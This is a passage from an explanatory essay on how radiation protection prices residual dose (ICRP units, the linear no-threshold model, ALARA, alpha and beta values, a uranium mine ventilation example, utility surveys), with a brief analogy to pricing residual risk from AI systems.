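# Putting a price on residual risk: radiation protection and the case of AI

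## Radiation dose, collective dose and residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen protective measures are in place. A nuclear power station still exposes its maintenance crews to some radiation after the operator has installed shielding, and an AI system can still do harm after its developer has added safeguards. In both cases somebody has to decide whether to spend more on protection.

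Radiation protection has an unusually explicit way of making that decision. Its main advisory body is the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity that grew out of the 1928 International Congress of Radiology. In 1973 the ICRP made it possible to put a price on a unit of radiation dose, summed over everyone exposed, and to compare that price with the cost of avoiding the dose. The ICRP has no legal powers, but nearly all national radiation rules follow its recommendations. The current set is *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection*. The ICRP is revising them, mainly to make the system simpler to understand and use, according to *The System of Radiological Protection for the Next Generation*.

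### Dose and its units

Ionising radiation carries enough energy to break chemical bonds in the body, including those in DNA. The basic measure of exposure is absorbed dose, the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue. Its unit is the gray, equal to one joule per kilogram.

Absorbed dose is a poor guide to health risk by itself, because some kinds of radiation do more damage per joule than others and some organs develop cancer more readily than others. The ICRP therefore applies two sets of weights. A radiation weight, w_R, reflects the type of radiation. A tissue weight, w_T, reflects how much of the total health risk falls on a given organ when radiation reaches the whole body evenly, and the tissue weights add up to one. The result is the effective dose:

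E = Σ_T w_T × Σ_R (w_R × D_T,R)

Here D_T,R is the absorbed dose that organ T receives from radiation of type R. Effective dose is measured in sieverts (Sv). One sievert is 1,000 millisieverts (mSv), or 100 rem, the older unit that American regulators still use.

In the ICRP's 1977 scheme, for example, the lungs had a weight of 0.12, so a worker whose lungs alone received 10 mSv had an effective dose of 1.2 mSv. In principle, that worker faced the same overall risk as a colleague who received 1.2 mSv over the whole body. The weights therefore let safety officers add the dose from inhaled dust to the dose from gamma rays emitted by a pipe.

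The weights are committee judgements and have changed over time. The weight for the gonads fell from 0.25 in 1977 to 0.20 in 1991 and 0.08 in 2007 (*The "As Low As Reasonably Achievable" (ALARA) principle*, 2019). The ICRP also calculates effective dose for an idealised "Reference Person", averaged over the sexes, although real risk varies with age and sex. *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection* (Harrison, Balonov and colleagues, 2021), the ICRP's later guidance, describes effective dose as an approximate indicator of possible risk and no substitute for a proper analysis of one person's case. A dose in sieverts therefore already depended on a good deal of policy before it was given a price.

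### Tissue damage and cancer

Radiation harms health in two ways. High doses kill so many cells that tissue visibly fails, as in skin burns. The ICRP calls these injuries tissue reactions, or deterministic effects. They occur only above a threshold dose and get worse as the dose rises further. Doctors do not expect to see them below an absorbed dose of roughly 100 milligray. A regulator can prevent them by keeping everyone under the threshold.

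A higher dose, by contrast, makes cancer more likely but not more severe. Specialists call such effects stochastic, meaning governed by chance, and put heritable genetic damage in the same class. The cancer appears years later, and no test can distinguish one caused by radiation from one that would have occurred anyway. Ahmed and Daw, of the International Atomic Energy Agency, point out in their 1980 article *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Radiation Protection* that researchers know the relation between dose and cancer fairly well at high doses, but that at low doses the few extra cases disappear among the many spontaneous ones.

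### The linear no-threshold model and collective dose

Regulators still need a risk estimate for low doses, so they assume the linear no-threshold model (LNT), in which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. On that assumption, the ICRP puts the combined harm from cancer and heritable effects at around 5% per sievert. This figure is for what the ICRP calls detriment, which weights cases by severity, so it is close to a probability of serious harm but not exactly a probability of death.

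The ICRP derived the figure by extrapolating from people who had received larger doses, and it halved the slope for solid cancers to allow for the weaker effect of radiation that arrives in small amounts. In *Essentials of the system of radiological protection*, Rühm, Applegate and colleagues (2025) defend LNT as a prudent basis for policy under uncertainty. Some critics argue that LNT overstates the risk of low doses, and others that it understates the risk.

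LNT does more than supply a risk figure, because it also permits people to add doses together. Take 1,000 people who each receive 1 mSv. Each has an added risk of 0.001 × 5%, or 1 in 20,000, and across the group that comes to 0.05 expected cases. Now take 10 people who each receive 100 mSv. Each has an added risk of 0.5%, or 1 in 200, and the group total is again 0.05. Multiplying dose by headcount gives 1 person-sievert in both groups. This sum is the collective dose, and under LNT it fixes the expected number of cancers whatever the size of the group:

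expected cases = k × (E₁ + E₂ + … + E_N) = k × S

where k is the risk per sievert, E₁ to E_N are the individual doses and S is the collective dose.

The step fails if the curve has any other shape. If risk rose with the square of the dose, the ten people at 100 mSv would face a hundred times as many expected cancers as the thousand people at 1 mSv, although the two groups have the same collective dose. With a threshold at 50 mSv, the larger group would face no added risk at all. A single price for a person-sievert makes sense only if a person-sievert always represents the same amount of harm, which requires risk to be proportional to dose.

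Harrison and colleagues describe two further assumptions besides LNT. A low dose spread over years must count the same as an equal dose received at once, and a dose from radioactive material inside the body must count the same as one from outside. Even if all three assumptions are granted, the ICRP treats collective dose mainly as a tool for comparing protection options and warns against using it to predict deaths from very small doses.

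### Three principles and the gap under the limit

The ICRP system has three principles. Justification requires that any decision that changes people's exposure do more good than harm. Optimisation requires operators to keep the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), taking economic and societal factors into account. The third principle, dose limitation, sets a fixed limit on each person's total dose from regulated sources. The limits apply to planned activities such as running a reactor, but not to patients, whose doses are part of their own treatment.

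Dose limits protect individuals from carrying an unfair share of the risk. The ten people at 100 mSv in the example above would each have received twice the American annual limit for radiation workers, which Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) gives as 5 rem, or 50 mSv. The limit for the public is 100 millirem, or 1 mSv. Collective dose doesn't show this difference, because both groups add up to 1 person-sievert. For that reason, Ahmed and Daw made the limit an overriding condition, so a practice that breaches it is unjustifiable even if its total benefits exceed its total costs.

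However, if risk has no threshold, a dose just below the limit is nearly as risky as one just above it. At 5% per sievert, a worker who receives the full 50 mSv in a year takes on an added risk of about 1 in 400 from that year's work. Few people would call that negligible, and a plant could often reduce it cheaply. The limit also ignores how many workers are exposed. A plant with 1,000 workers just under the limit and a plant with ten both comply, though the expected harm is a hundred times larger at the first. Ahmed and Daw therefore argued that low individual risk was not enough and that the total harm to society also had to be reduced.

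The difficulty is deciding how far to reduce the dose. "As low as achievable" would give no stopping point, because under LNT every further reduction brings some benefit and engineers can nearly always achieve one more. Suppose a job has a collective dose of 1 person-sievert, and each layer of shielding halves the dose that gets through. The first layer saves 0.5 person-sievert, or 0.025 expected cases. The tenth costs as much as the first but saves only about 0.001 person-sievert, or roughly a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing a single case.

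The word "reasonably" is meant to determine where dose reduction stops, and its meaning has been contentious for decades. NRC's *ALARA*, the definition that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies, calls for "every reasonable effort" to keep exposures as far below the limits as practical. It lists considerations such as the state of technology and the economics of improvements, but gives no rate for trading money against dose. In July 2026 the NRC proposed deleting ALARA from its rules, arguing that people had come to read it as a demand for dose reduction "without a reasonable stopping point", Nuclear News reported. According to the ICRP, optimisation aims for the appropriate level of protection, which need not be the lowest dose.

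### From "lowest possible" to "reasonably achievable"

The ICRP's wording changed as experts accepted that some risk would always remain. In 1950 it recommended that users of radiation make every effort to reduce exposure "to the lowest possible level". This was plausible for X-ray rooms and radium stores, where a bit more lead or a quicker procedure might be enough. During the 1950s the phrase became "as low as practicable", which the ICRP used in its first numbered publication, from 1959. The new phrase brought in feasibility without mentioning cost.

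The ICRP brought cost into its recommendations in 1966, when, according to *The scientific nature of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model*, it asked for doses as low as "readily achievable, economic and social consequences being taken into account". By then its concern had moved from well-documented tissue injuries to cancers whose risk it could hardly quantify, and it wanted users of radiation to weigh that uncertain risk against the benefits of the activity.

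A measure is readily achievable if it is easy to carry out, and reasonably achievable if the gain is worth the effort, which an operator can judge only by comparing the two. ICRP's *Implications of Commission recommendations* (1973) already uses the final wording, "as low as is reasonably achievable", in its abstract, though its full title still has "readily achievable". Histories often date the final wording to 1977, when it appeared in the ICRP's general recommendations. The 1973 abstract also gives a stopping rule that the earlier phrases lacked: operators should reduce harm until any further reduction matters less than the effort needed to obtain it.

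American regulators made the change soon afterwards. Between 1975 and 1976, according to the Health Physics Society, they replaced the federal requirement to keep exposures as far below the limits as "practicable" with one to keep them as far below as "reasonably achievable". Britain kept "practicable" in its own formula, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which requires a duty-holder to reduce a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

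### The value of a statistical life

To compare harm with the effort of reducing it, an operator needs both in the same unit, usually money. Economists' standard way to express small risks of death in money is the value of a statistical life (VSL). It is the amount people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's explanatory page *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives a simple example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Across the group, that means one fewer expected death, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $100 × 100,000, or $10 million. This figure is not the price of a particular person's life, and it does not indicate what anyone would pay to avoid certain death. To prevent that misreading, the agency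 has proposed the name "value of mortality risk reduction".

Economists derive these figures from the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs, from what people spend on smoke detectors and safer cars, and from surveys. The results vary widely. The agency's 1983 guidance gave a range of $0.7 million to $12.9 million in 2001 dollars, and its current default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. There is also evidence that people will pay more to avoid death from cancer than death in an accident, which matters for radiation because cancer is the main concern.

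A VSL and a risk coefficient are enough to price a dose. If avoiding a death is worth $10 million, and one treats the 5% per sievert as a risk of death, avoiding a person-sievert is worth about $500,000, or $5,000 per person-rem. Radiation specialists call such a price the alpha value, the amount an organisation is prepared to spend to avoid one unit of collective dose.

### Residual risk in radiation and in AI

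In the ICRP vocabulary, the counterpart to residual risk is residual dose, which operators can calculate. Projected dose is what people would receive with no protection, averted dose is what the protective measures prevent, and residual dose is what is left. If two layers of the imaginary shield cut a job's collective dose from 1 person-sievert to 0.25, the residual dose corresponds to about 0.0125 expected cases. Under LNT, the expected number of cases stays above zero while anyone receives any dose, so no clear line divides safety from danger, as Japan's Ministry of the Environment explains in *Three Fundamental Principles of Radiological Protection*.

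The same arithmetic extends to accidents. The ICRP uses the term "potential exposure" for a dose that may never occur, such as one that would take an equipment failure to cause. The risk is then the chance of the failure combined with the chance that the resulting dose does harm. Unlike a worker's dose, which a badge can record, the probability of a rare accident can't be measured directly and has to be estimated with a model.

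For an AI system, residual risk is the chance and scale of harm that remain once the developer's and user's safeguards are in place. A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, screen what users type, monitor for misuse and restrict access to the most capable version. Some harmful requests will still get through, and the system will sometimes fail in ordinary use. Like a plant operator, the developer can almost always do a little more to reduce the risk, but this may require more money, cause delay or make the system less useful.

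A radiation safety officer can measure a dose in sieverts, add it to other people's doses and multiply the total by an agreed risk coefficient. AI developers have no agreed measure of exposure to which harm is proportional, and the harms range from the defrauding of a pensioner to, on some accounts, human extinction. One could count incidents, money lost, deaths, or changes in the probability of a catastrophe, but each of these would need its own argument for why one unit is worth as much as the next. Can AI harm be given a unit and a price, as radiation harm was? Would such a price help anyone decide when to stop adding safeguards, or would it mislead them?

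## The ICRP method for choosing how much protection to buy

In Publication 22 (1973), the ICRP proposed a calculation for deciding when a dose is as low as reasonably achievable. The operator values the remaining collective dose in money, adds the cost of protection, and picks the level of protection that makes the sum smallest. Publication 26 (1977) made optimisation one of the ICRP's three principles, and Publication 37 (1983) set out the mathematics in full. Publication 55, *Optimization and Decision Making in Radiological Protection* (1990), covers further methods for factors that are hard to express in money, and applies all of them to the same small uranium mine.

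### The cost of protection and the cost of harm

The method starts from the question of whether an activity is worthwhile at all. Ahmed and Daw write its net benefit to society, B, as:

B = V − (P + X + Y)

Here V is the gross benefit of the activity, P is the ordinary cost of production, X is the cost of radiation protection, and Y is the money value of the harm from the dose that remains. Thicker shielding doesn't usually change what a plant produces, so V and P are the same for every protection option, and the option with the largest net benefit is the one with the smallest X + Y. This shortcut fails when protection changes the benefit. The ICRP gave the protection of patients as an example, since a weaker X-ray beam may produce a less useful picture.

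X includes equipment, maintenance, materials and staff time. Money that the operator has already spent doesn't count, because only the cost of a change can affect the decision. An operator buys a fan once but its workers receive a dose every year, so the analyst has to convert the purchase price into an annual cost:

X_a = X_p × r(1 + r)^n / ((1 + r)^n − 1)

where X_p is the purchase price, r the interest rate and n the number of years the equipment lasts. For example, a $100,000 fan that lasts ten years costs about $12,950 a year at 5% interest.

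S is the collective dose people still receive with the option in place. The ICRP advised analysts to estimate it realistically, whereas checks against a dose limit usually rest on pessimistic assumptions. The two dose estimates for the same job can therefore differ without either being wrong.

The alpha value (α) converts S into money:

Y = α × S

At an alpha of $20,000 per person-sievert, an option that leaves 0.5 person-sievert a year has a harm cost of $10,000 a year. This step relies on the linear no-threshold model.

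### The rule for when to stop

Suppose an operator is considering a move from option A to option B, which costs more and leaves a smaller dose. B is at least as good as A if its total cost is no higher:

X_B + αS_B ≤ X_A + αS_A

Rearranging gives:

(X_B − X_A) / (S_A − S_B) ≤ α

The left-hand side is the extra cost per unit of dose avoided. The operator should therefore keep buying protection as long as each further person-sievert costs no more than alpha to avoid. Where protection can vary continuously, as with the thickness of a concrete wall, the steps become infinitely small and the rule becomes dX/dS = −α, with a minus sign because cost rises as dose falls.

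Alpha makes this a stopping rule. Without it, an analyst can still calculate the cost per person-sievert of each option, which the ICRP calls cost-effectiveness analysis. That is enough to discard an option that costs more than another and leaves a higher dose. But the ICRP did not accept cost-effectiveness analysis as optimisation, because it includes no trade-off between money and dose and so gives no reason to stop at one option rather than the next.

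Ahmed and Daw pointed out that an order-of-magnitude estimate of alpha is sometimes enough, because some dose reductions are very cheap and others are very expensive for a trivial gain.

### Ventilating a uranium mine

The mine in Publication 55 employs 17 people. They receive radiation from gamma rays and from breathing in uranium dust and the decay products of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ore. The drillers receive the highest doses. Better ventilation reduces the inhaled part, and the options differ in airflow and in whether small additional fans clear the air in the dead ends where miners work. The figures come from a 1984 French study by Lombard and colleagues.

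| Option | Protection cost, X ($ a year) | Collective dose, S (person-Sv a year) | 4 drillers (mSv a year each) | 4 other miners (mSv a year each) | Remaining 9 (mSv a year each) | Discomfort from the airflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base case) | 0 | 0.686 | 55.2 | 41.8 | 33.1 | None |
| 1 | 10,400 | 0.561 | 40.8 | 34.5 | 28.9 | No problem |
| 2 | 17,200 | 0.357 | 28.4 | 22.3 | 17.1 | Slight |
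| 3 | 18,500 | 0.335 | 26.0 | 21.0 | 16.3 | Slight |
| 4 | 32,200 | 0.196 | 17.5 | 12.6 | 8.4 | Severe |
| 5 | 35,500 | 0.178 | 15.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 | Work difficult |

The ICRP used an alpha of $20,000 per person-sievert. At the 5% risk per sievert described earlier, that is $400,000 for each expected case of cancer or heritable harm avoided. Option 1 has a harm cost of $20,000 × 0.561 = $11,220 and a total cost of $21,620. Option 2 lowers the harm cost to $7,140 but costs $6,800 more in protection, which raises the total to $24,340. The totals keep rising for the remaining options, so option 1 is the cheapest of the five.

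The stopping rule gives the same answer. Going from option 1 to option 2 costs $6,800 and avoids 0.204 person-sievert, or about $33,000 per person-sievert. That is more than $20,000, so the operator stays at option 1. The table below shows the cost of each step and the total costs for a lower alpha and two higher ones. The lowest total in each column is in bold.

| Option | Extra cost per person-Sv avoided, compared with the option above | X + Y at α = $10,000 | X + Y at α = $20,000 | X + Y at α = $50,000 | X + Y at α = $200,000 |
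|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | **$16,010** | **$21,620** | $38,450 | $122,600 |
| 2 | $33,000 | $20,770 | $24,340 | **$35,050** | $88,600 |
| 3 | $59,000 | $21,850 | $25,200 | $35,250 | $85,500 |
| 4 | $99,000 | $34,160 | $36,120 | $42,000 | $71,400 |
| 5 | $183,000 | $37,280 | $39,060 | $44,400 | **$71,100** |

Halving alpha to $10,000 leaves option 1 as the best choice. At $50,000 the best choice is option 2, and at $200,000 it is option 5, the most expensive. Based on the step costs, option 1 is best up to an alpha of about $33,000, option 2 up to $59,000, option 3 up to $99,000 and option 4 up to $183,000. Ahmed and Daw found published alphas ranging from $1,000 to $100,000 per person-sievert in 1980, a range in which any of the first four options could be best.

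The health gains are small in absolute terms because the mine is small. Under option 1, the crew's annual dose corresponds to 0.028 expected cases, or about one every 36 years of mining. Under option 4, it is about one case per century. Moving from option 1 to option 4 costs $21,800 a year, or about $1.2 million (in 1980s dollars) per expected case avoided. Even after adjusting for inflation, that is far below the US Environmental Protection Agency's default value of a statistical life, so $20,000 was a low price by that standard.

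The table leaves out option 0, whose total cost at an alpha of $20,000 is only $13,720, well below that of option 1. The ICRP excluded it before the calculation because the drillers would have received 55.2 mSv a year, above the annual limit of 50 mSv. On cost alone the mine would have bought no ventilation, so only the dose limit justified the first $10,400.

Option 0 also shows a weakness in the stopping rule. The step from option 0 to option 1 costs about $83,000 per person-sievert, more than either of the next two steps. If alpha were $55,000 and option 0 were permitted, an operator who looked only one step ahead would refuse option 1 and stop, even though option 2 has a lower total cost ($36,835) than option 0 ($37,730). The ICRP noted that the step method can fail in this way when the cost per unit of dose doesn't rise steadily from one option to the next, and that the analyst then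 has to compare total costs.

### What collective dose hides

Option 1 leaves each driller with 40.8 mSv a year, which adds about 1 in 490 to that person's risk for every year worked. The formula does not account for individual doses, so the result would be the same if all 17 people received 33 mSv each, which gives the same collective dose of 0.561 person-sievert.

*One of the Implications of Monetary Reference Value*, a Brazilian conference poster by Perez, Sahyun and colleagues, makes this objection by reworking the mine example. It compares the doses with the ICRP's 1990 limit for workers of 100 mSv over five years, an average of 20 mSv a year. Under option 1 all three groups exceed that average, and the drillers receive twice as much. Under options 2 and 3 the drillers and the next four miners still exceed it. Perez and colleagues therefore recommended option 4, under which the drillers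 receive 17.5 mSv, and concluded that collective dose alone is not enough to optimise protection.

They calculated that option 4 corresponds to an alpha of about $175,000 per person-sievert, nearly nine times the ICRP's figure of $20,000. That number is the slope of a smooth curve they drew through the options. If only the mine's few actual options are compared, option 4 requires an alpha just above $99,000, which is still far above the ICRP's figure.

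The newer limit also changes the result, even if alpha stays the same. If the law rules out options 1, 2 and 3, only options 4 and 5 remain, and option 4 has the lower total at an alpha of $20,000. The method gives option 0 with no limit, option 1 with a limit of 50 mSv, and option 4 with an average of 20 mSv. Each is the cheapest option allowed. In this mine, an alpha of $20,000 was too low to affect the decision.

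### The beta term

The ICRP had anticipated the problem of unequal doses. In Publication 37 it added a second term to the cost of harm, so that dose to highly exposed people costs more. In the simplified form that Publication 55 uses, this is:

Y = αS + Σ_j β_j S_j

The analyst sorts people into bands by individual dose. S_j is the collective dose to people in band j, and β_j is the extra price per person-sievert in that band. The ICRP's illustrative values for β_j were zero below 5 mSv a year, $40,000 per person-sievert between 5 and 15 mSv, and $80,000 between 15 and 50 mSv. Alpha was $20,000 in every band, so avoiding a person-sievert was worth $100,000 in the top band and $20,000 in the bottom one.

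Under option 4 only the four drillers are in the top band. Together they receive 0.070 person-sievert, and the other 13 people receive 0.126 person-sievert in the middle band. The cost of harm is:

Y = ($20,000 × 0.196) + ($40,000 × 0.126) + ($80,000 × 0.070) = $14,560

Adding $32,200 for protection brings the total for option 4 to about $46,800. Under options 1, 2 and 3 everyone is in the top band, and the totals are $66,500, $52,900 and $52,000. The total for option 5 is $48,700. The beta term therefore moves the optimum from option 1 to option 4 without a stricter limit.

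But the result depends on where the bands begin. Under option 3, nine of the miners receive 16.3 mSv, just inside the top band. Moving the boundary from 15 to 17 mSv would put them in the middle band and reduce the total for option 3 to about $46,100, slightly below options 4 and 5, without changing anyone's dose or risk. The ICRP called its beta values arbitrary and recommended testing how much the answer depended on the prices and the bands.

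The ICRP gave two reasons for assigning a higher cost to high individual doses. People's aversion to a risk may grow faster than the risk itself, and managers have to restrict what a worker close to the dose limit can do, which causes practical problems. It also noted that αS alone is often a good enough approximation if all individual doses are small.

It is less clear that workers themselves would pay more for dose reduction when their risk is already high. Eeckhoudt, Schieber and colleagues (1999), in *Monetary Value of the Man-Sievert for Public Exposure Versus Worker Exposure*, modelled how much a risk-averse person would pay for a small reduction in the chance of a radiation-induced cancer. In the model, people who started with a lower risk would pay 0.2% to 2% more. The model treats cancer as a loss of wealth, and other assumptions could reverse so small a difference, but the result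 does not support a price that rises fivefold with dose. Fairness is the better argument for beta, because society may want to spend more on four drillers who carry a large share of the risk, whether or not the drillers would pay that much themselves.

Operators have not adopted the formula. According to *The values and the uses of the reference monetary value* (2020), a report on an international survey, no survey of the nuclear industry had reported beta values in use. Some utilities get a similar effect more simply, with alpha values that rise with individual dose.

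### Discomfort and the ICRP's final choice

Although the beta term favoured option 4, the ICRP recommended option 3 because the airflow causes severe discomfort under option 4 and only slight discomfort under option 3.

The ICRP saw no easy way to put a price on discomfort, so it also tried multi-attribute utility analysis, which replaces money with scores. The analyst scores each option from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) on every factor, then takes a weighted average of the scores. The ICRP gave discomfort half the weight of cost. Option 3 came first with 0.600, barely ahead of option 2 (0.589) and option 4 (0.587). When the ICRP reduced the weight of discomfort to that of collective dose, option 4 came first.

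The ICRP concluded that the factors and weights determine the answer, and the choice of technique matters much less. It confirmed this by redoing the simple and extended cost-benefit analyses as utility scores, which gave the same results. The argument about the mine is therefore about how much weight to give discomfort and high individual doses, which can't be decided by calculation.

The decision still implies a price. Options 2 and 3 have the same discomfort rating, so choosing option 3 over option 2 means paying $59,000 for each additional person-sievert avoided, almost three times the alpha the ICRP started with.

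### From formula to process

During the 1990s the ICRP moved further from the formula. Its 1990 recommendations, Publication 60, introduced the dose constraint, a cap on the dose that any individual may receive from a particular source. The planner sets the constraint below the dose limit and discards any option that exceeds it before comparing the rest. The constraint was meant to limit the unfairness that a purely economic comparison can produce.

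A constraint protects the most exposed people without anyone having to choose a set of betas, but someone still has to choose the constraint, and that choice comes close to deciding which option is selected. In the mine, with alpha at $20,000, a constraint of 30 mSv a year leads to option 2, 27 mSv to option 3, and 20 mSv to option 4.

ICRP next changed the method. *The Optimisation of Radiological Protection* (2005), a consultation draft of the report that became part of Publication 101, describes optimisation as a broad process of judgement that had begun with a focus on cost-benefit comparisons. Quantitative methods remain an input but should never be the only one. Stakeholders, the people with an interest in a decision, should help to frame it. The process ends when the decision-maker has taken their views into account and chosen the most appropriate option in the circumstances. Regulators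 should generally examine the operator's procedures and judgements rather than the specific outcome. The 2007 recommendations, Publication 103, kept this approach.

The ICRP's main reason was that one price for every person-sievert involves value judgements that many decision-makers don't share. Publication 55 had already explained that a single alpha treats a worker's dose as equivalent to a dose to the public, and a tiny dose to each of a vast number of people as equivalent to a large dose to a few. It suggested that experienced decision-makers had sensed these assumptions and rejected them. By 2005 the ICRP also wanted to give more weight to individual rights and fairness, and to reach decisions that everyone involved could accept. It had growing doubts about collective dose, particularly for public exposures spread over very long times and large areas.

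The ICRP described the change as an evolution, which is fair in that even Publication 37, its most mathematical report on the subject, called optimisation "basically an intuitive process" and the calculations an aid. But the criterion for when to stop reducing doses changed much more. In 1973, a dose was low enough when the next reduction would cost more than it was worth. In the 2005 draft, it is low enough when the decision-maker selects an option after proper consultation, which establishes who decides and how, but not how much protection is enough.

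Practitioners have complained about the result. Coates (2018), in *What does ‘reasonable’ mean?*, summarised a consultation by the International Radiation Protection Association (IRPA), of which he was president. One comment was "We have lost our way a bit", and another was that people were minimising doses and neglecting the word "reasonable". He asked whether new guidance should contain numbers or only a list of factors and pitfalls. An IRPA statement acknowledges that it is easy to reject huge spending on a trivial risk, but that the judgement becomes much less clear as the cost falls, the risk rises or the public becomes concerned. *The Three R's Of Reasonable* identifies a gap between the themes on which guidance agrees and how they are applied in real situations.

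These complaints have merit. An operator who has consulted everybody can still be asked why it didn't add one more fan, and without a price it has no general answer. A price gives it one, but in the mine example that answer depends heavily on the values chosen. With an alpha of $20,000 the operator stops at option 1, and with the ICRP's betas it stops at option 4.

The strongest argument for keeping a number comes from ICRP Publication 55. It accepted that a person may reach a good decision without writing anything down, but warned that other people may be unable to follow the reasoning or repeat it in a similar case. If the owner of two identical mines chose option 3 at one and option 5 at the other, each after careful consultation, it would be paying $59,000 at the margin to avoid a person-sievert in the first mine and $183,000 in the second. Neither the owner nor the miners would know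 about this difference unless somebody divided the extra cost of each option by the extra dose it avoided.

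## What nuclear utilities pay to avoid a unit of dose

Most nuclear operators have an explicit price for avoiding a unit of dose, called an alpha value. In 2017 the Nuclear Protection Evaluation Centre (CEPN), a French research body, asked regulators and utilities whether they used one. Électricité de France (EDF), which runs the French reactors, had requested the survey because it was considering changing its own prices. Answers came from 21 countries. According to *The values and the uses of the reference monetary value*, 176 of the 220 reactors in the results (80%) had a price, but only three of the 18 regulators that replied used or recommended one.

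The Czech regulator lists its prices for avoiding dose in a decree, and operators must justify using other figures. Slovakia's health authority keeps a similar list for its own use. Andresz, Schieber and Jobert (2018) report in *Détermination et utilisations de la valeur monétaire de l'homme-sievert* that each list has seven prices for different doses and situations, from €30 to €600 per person-millisievert. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets no price for dose but suggests €3 million for preventing one cancer, which comes to €150 per person-millisievert at a risk of 5% per sievert. Most other regulators, when asked, said optimisation was the operator's job.

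### The prices and how plants use them

Utilities usually quote alpha per person-millisievert, a thousandth of a person-sievert. Among utilities with a single price, it ranged from €446 to €5,000, with a median of €1,200. That median equals €1.2 million per person-sievert, or €24 million per expected case of cancer or heritable harm. The median is 60 times the $20,000 per person-sievert in the ICRP's uranium mine example, far more than inflation since the 1980s can explain. At the median price, the mine's owner would have bought the most expensive ventilation option.

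About half of the utilities that replied directly to CEPN used several prices instead of one. The table gives examples from *Reference monetary values of the man.sievert reported by utilities* (2020), the survey's list of answers.

| Operator | Price (2017 € per person-mSv) | What the price depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cernavoda, Romania | 570 | Same for every job |
| Forsmark, Sweden | 1,100 | Same for every job |
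| Cook, United States | 2,014 | Same for every job |
| Cofrentes, Spain | 5,000 | Same for every job |
| Krško, Slovenia | 1,000 or 2,600 | Whether the job's collective dose exceeds 50 person-mSv |
| EDF, France (2002 prices) | 650, 1,300 or 1,800 | Each worker's annual dose |
| Leibstadt, Switzerland | 273 to 2,730 | Each worker's annual dose |
| Exelon, United States | 1,780 to 7,120 | The plant's place in an industry ranking for radiation protection |
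| Tokyo Electric, Fukushima | 44.5 to 8,900 | Average individual dose for the task |

Some of these prices have moved far from a valuation of health. Exelon pays four times as much to avoid a person-millisievert at a plant in the bottom quarter of its ranking as at one in the top quarter, although the expected harm is the same at both. The company is using the price to push its weaker plants to improve.

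Plants look up the price between one and ten times a year, for large decisions such as installing a filtration system, chemically cleaning contaminated pipework, fitting permanent shielding or reducing reactor power while people work. Respondents agreed that the calculation was only one part of the decision, and it was not uncommon for a project to go ahead even when it cost more than the calculation justified.

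### Three ways to derive a price

Some of the spread comes from differences in national income and in when the price was last updated. Andresz and colleagues attribute more of it to method, because utilities have included different things in the price.

The oldest approach, human capital, values a death by the economic output lost. In a 1999 example for France, Eeckhoudt and colleagues took output per head of 135,000 francs a year and assumed that a radiation-induced cancer shortens life by 16 years, which gave about 2.2 million francs per case. They multiplied this by their risk coefficient for the public, 7.3% per sievert, to get 160,000 francs per person-sievert, or about €24 per person-millisievert.

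The calculation is easy to do from national statistics, and most utilities that introduced a price in the 1990s used it. But it counts only lost output, leaving out pain, fear and anything else that people would pay to avoid. Engström (2025), a Swedish medical physicist, objects in *Occupational Radiological Protection* that it also values retired and unemployed people less than workers. Cernavoda based its price of €570 on human capital, one of the lowest single values in the survey.

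A second approach infers the price from past spending. Lochard, Maccia and Pages (1982) did this for French reactors in *La valeur implicite de l'homme-sievert travailleur*, calculating the value of a person-sievert implied by each protection measure that operators had already adopted. A price found this way, like the one implied by the ICRP's final choice at the uranium mine, reflects whatever the decision-makers cared about, including things they never wrote down. Its weakness is that past decisions become the standard whether or not they were good. If an operator overspent on one shield to satisfy a nervous inspector, that overspending is built into the price used for the next one.

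Estimates based on the extra pay for dangerous jobs are of the same kind, but they assume that workers know the risks and can easily change jobs. Engström doubts both assumptions.

In the third approach, now the most common in health economics, researchers ask people what they would pay for a small reduction in risk. In principle, the answers cover lost income, suffering and dread together. Researchers who asked workers at French nuclear plants in the 1990s derived a value of 3 million francs per cancer death from their answers. Eeckhoudt and colleagues converted this to 220,000 francs per person-sievert, or about €34 per person-millisievert, which is not much above their human capital figure.

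Later surveys have produced much larger values. A 2013 French government report that drew on hundreds of such studies recommended a VSL of €3 million, more than six times the nuclear workers' figure. In Britain, *Research review shows that nuclear safety is valued too low* (2017) reports that a review led by Philip Thomas of the University of Bristol concluded that the £1.83 million per life used in British nuclear safety spending had no basis in evidence. The reviewers suggested £16 million to £22 million, which would raise a price of dose derived from the value of a life about tenfold.

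Some utilities combine methods for setting the price, and others use none. Cook combined the value of a statistical life with the annual cost of employing a worker, so its price includes a saving to the plant as well as a gain in health. Vattenfall, the Swedish company that runs Forsmark, based its price on what other operators used.

### Électricité de France and risk aversion

EDF adopted its first prices in 1992. Berthet and colleagues made the price climb steeply as a worker's annual dose approached the legal limit, a system they described in *Valeurs de référence de l'unité de dose collective professionnelle* (1992). EDF wanted to share dose out fairly as well as reduce the total. Eeckhoudt and colleagues explain that fairness matters more for workers than for the public because protecting some workers can mean exposing others, such as the crew that installs a shield.

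Where the ICRP proposed a separate beta term for this purpose, EDF built the premium into alpha itself:

α(d) = α_base × (d / d₀)^a

Here d is the worker's annual dose, d₀ is the dose at which the premium starts (usually 1 mSv) and the exponent a expresses how strongly the operator objects to unequal doses. Andresz and colleagues give EDF's exponent as 0.5. With that value, avoiding a person-millisievert is worth four times as much for a worker at 16 mSv a year as for one at 1 mSv. Engström cites recommended exponents of 1.2 to 1.9, which would raise that ratio to between 28 and 194. No measurement can settle which exponent is right, and the choice can affect the price more than the value assigned to a life does.

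A 2002 update left EDF with the three prices in the table. After the 2017 survey, EDF formed a working group of staff from the units that used the system, and in March 2020 it adopted the group's proposals. Jobert, Descamps and colleagues (2021), in *La nouvelle valeur monétaire de référence de l'Homme.Sievert à Électricité de France*, list the grounds for the change:

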